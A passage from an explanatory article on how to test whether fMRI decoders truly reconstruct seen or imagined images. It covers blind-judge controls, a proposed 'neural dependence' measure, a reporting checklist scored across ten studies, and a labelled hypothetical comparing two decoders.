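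The judges also describe pictures made from scans for other targets in the same category, without knowing which scan produced each picture. A description such as "a brown dog on grass" fits many dog photographs. If the details match the target just as often when the scan is for a different dog photograph, they came from the category or the generator. A decoder that only identifies would get the category right, but its finer details would be no more accurate with the target's own scan than with the other one.

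Judges should not have to decide whether a picture looks genuine. Kamitani and Shirakawa cite an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which reviewers mistook 32% of ChatGPT-written scientific abstracts for real ones. A language model could replace human judges, but if it has learned the same patterns as the generator, it may fill the same gaps in the same way.

When a person imagines something new, there is no target picture to compare with the descriptions. Zhang and colleagues suggest asking participants to draw or describe afterwards what they imagined. Researchers could also ask participants to imagine new combinations of familiar elements, such as a red circle above a blue square, because they can make the target picture without showing it to anyone. In either case, written descriptions are a coarse test, since few judges would mention the exact texture of an animal's fur.

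### A proposed measure and checklist

In their November 2026 review of imagery decoding, Zhang and colleagues combine the null-input controls into a measure they call *neural dependence*. Write S for the average score with the correct trial's activity, S₀ for the average score with another trial's activity, and c for chance. Neural dependence is

D = S − S₀

and its normalised form is

D / (S − c)

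They calculate D twice, once with activity from any other target and once with activity from a different target in the same category. A decoder that detects only categories has a positive D in the first case and a D of zero in the second. The normalised form of D can exceed 1 if the null score falls below chance. For a decoder that outputs only labels, the normalised form is always 1, so it adds nothing to an ordinary accuracy test.

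The same review proposes a checklist of ten items that imagery studies should report. Zhang and colleagues applied it to ten studies from 2010 to 2026. The table shows how many studies reported each item in a form readers could check.

| Item | What to report | Fully | Partly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null inputs | Scores with another trial's activity, including one from the same category | 1 | 5 |
| New categories | Accuracy on categories absent from training | 4 | 3 |
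| Two kinds of measure | Separate scores for visual detail and meaning, and the rule for choosing distractors | 0 | 6 |
| Vividness | Whether scores rise with how vividly people imagine | 0 | 2 |
| Recovery check | What the generator produces from the true features | 0 | 0 |
| Training and test overlap | Shared clusters, and how varied the predictions are | 0 | 0 |
| Selection of outputs | How many outputs the method made, and how the researchers chose which to show | 3 | 2 |
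| Independent trials | A split by whole trials, runs or sessions | 9 | 0 |
| Type of imagery | Whether people held, recalled or invented the image | 9 | 0 |
| Eyes | Whether they were open or closed | 2 | 1 |

None of the ten studies reported in checkable form every item that applied to it. Some items did not apply to every study, and several studies appeared before researchers had raised these concerns. Zhang and colleagues added six of the items while scoring and did not measure whether different scorers would agree. They say the counts describe reporting habits, not the quality of the studies.

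Both the measure and the checklist are proposals that nobody has yet validated. The checklist also has no item for descriptions by blind judges or for accuracy at several list lengths.

### One decoder, two outcomes

Suppose a decoder uses fMRI scans to tell which of ten concepts a person is looking at, such as a dog, a boat or a guitar, and is right 80% of the time. It also passes its decoded features to a generator, which produces a realistic picture. The researchers want to claim that the system reconstructs what people see. They have 1,000 test photographs, 100 of each concept.

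The table compares two hypothetical versions of this decoder. The first detects only the concept. The second also picks the right photograph over another of the same concept 80% of the time. The results for pairs and long lists follow from these assumptions and the bell-curve model of how the second decoder chooses within a concept. The values in the last three rows are invented but plausible.

| Test | Detects only the concept | Recovers more |
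|---|---|---|
| Choice from ten concepts | 80% | 80% |
| The same, with another trial's activity | 10% | 10% |
| The same, with no activity in training or testing | 10% | 10% |
| Pairs with random distractors | 85% | 88% |
| Pairs from the same concept | 50% | 80% |
| Choice from 100 photographs, ten per concept | 8% | 32% |
| Choice from all 1,000 photographs | 0.8% | 9% |
| Choice from ten concepts, with the right one absent from training | 0% | 45% |
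| Pairs from the same concept, compared by pixels | 50% | 65% |
| Details that blind judges get right | 30% | 48% |

The first four tests barely separate the two decoders. Pairs from the same concept and longer lists both separate them clearly. On the longer lists, the first decoder stays at eight times chance while the second rises to 32 and then 90 times chance.

Neural dependence also varies with the choice of distractors. With random distractors, the second decoder scores 88% with the right scan and about 85% with a scan of another photograph of the same concept, so its normalised neural dependence is (88 − 85)/(88 − 50), or 0.08. With distractors from the same concept, the two scores are 80% and 50%, and the value is 1. The same decoder would therefore look almost entirely dependent on categories in one study and not at all in another, although Zhang and colleagues intend the normalised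 measure to be comparable across studies.

The first decoder's 0% accuracy on concepts missing from its training data needs a further check. Suppose the researchers replace some of its training photographs with pictures of thirty new concepts, none of them dogs, and its accuracy on dogs rises from 0% to 40%. That would mean the scans contained information that the original decoder could not use. Until they retest the retrained decoder, the researchers can say only that the original identifies which of ten concepts a person is viewing, and that its picture of a dog illustrates the label "dog".

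The judges' descriptions show what the second decoder recovers. The judges get 48% of the details right when the decoder is given the correct scans, and 30% when it is given scans of other photographs of the same concept. Suppose the correct scans improve only the details about the dog's position and apparent size, not its colour. The researchers can then report that the decoder recovers position and size, and that the colour came from the generator.
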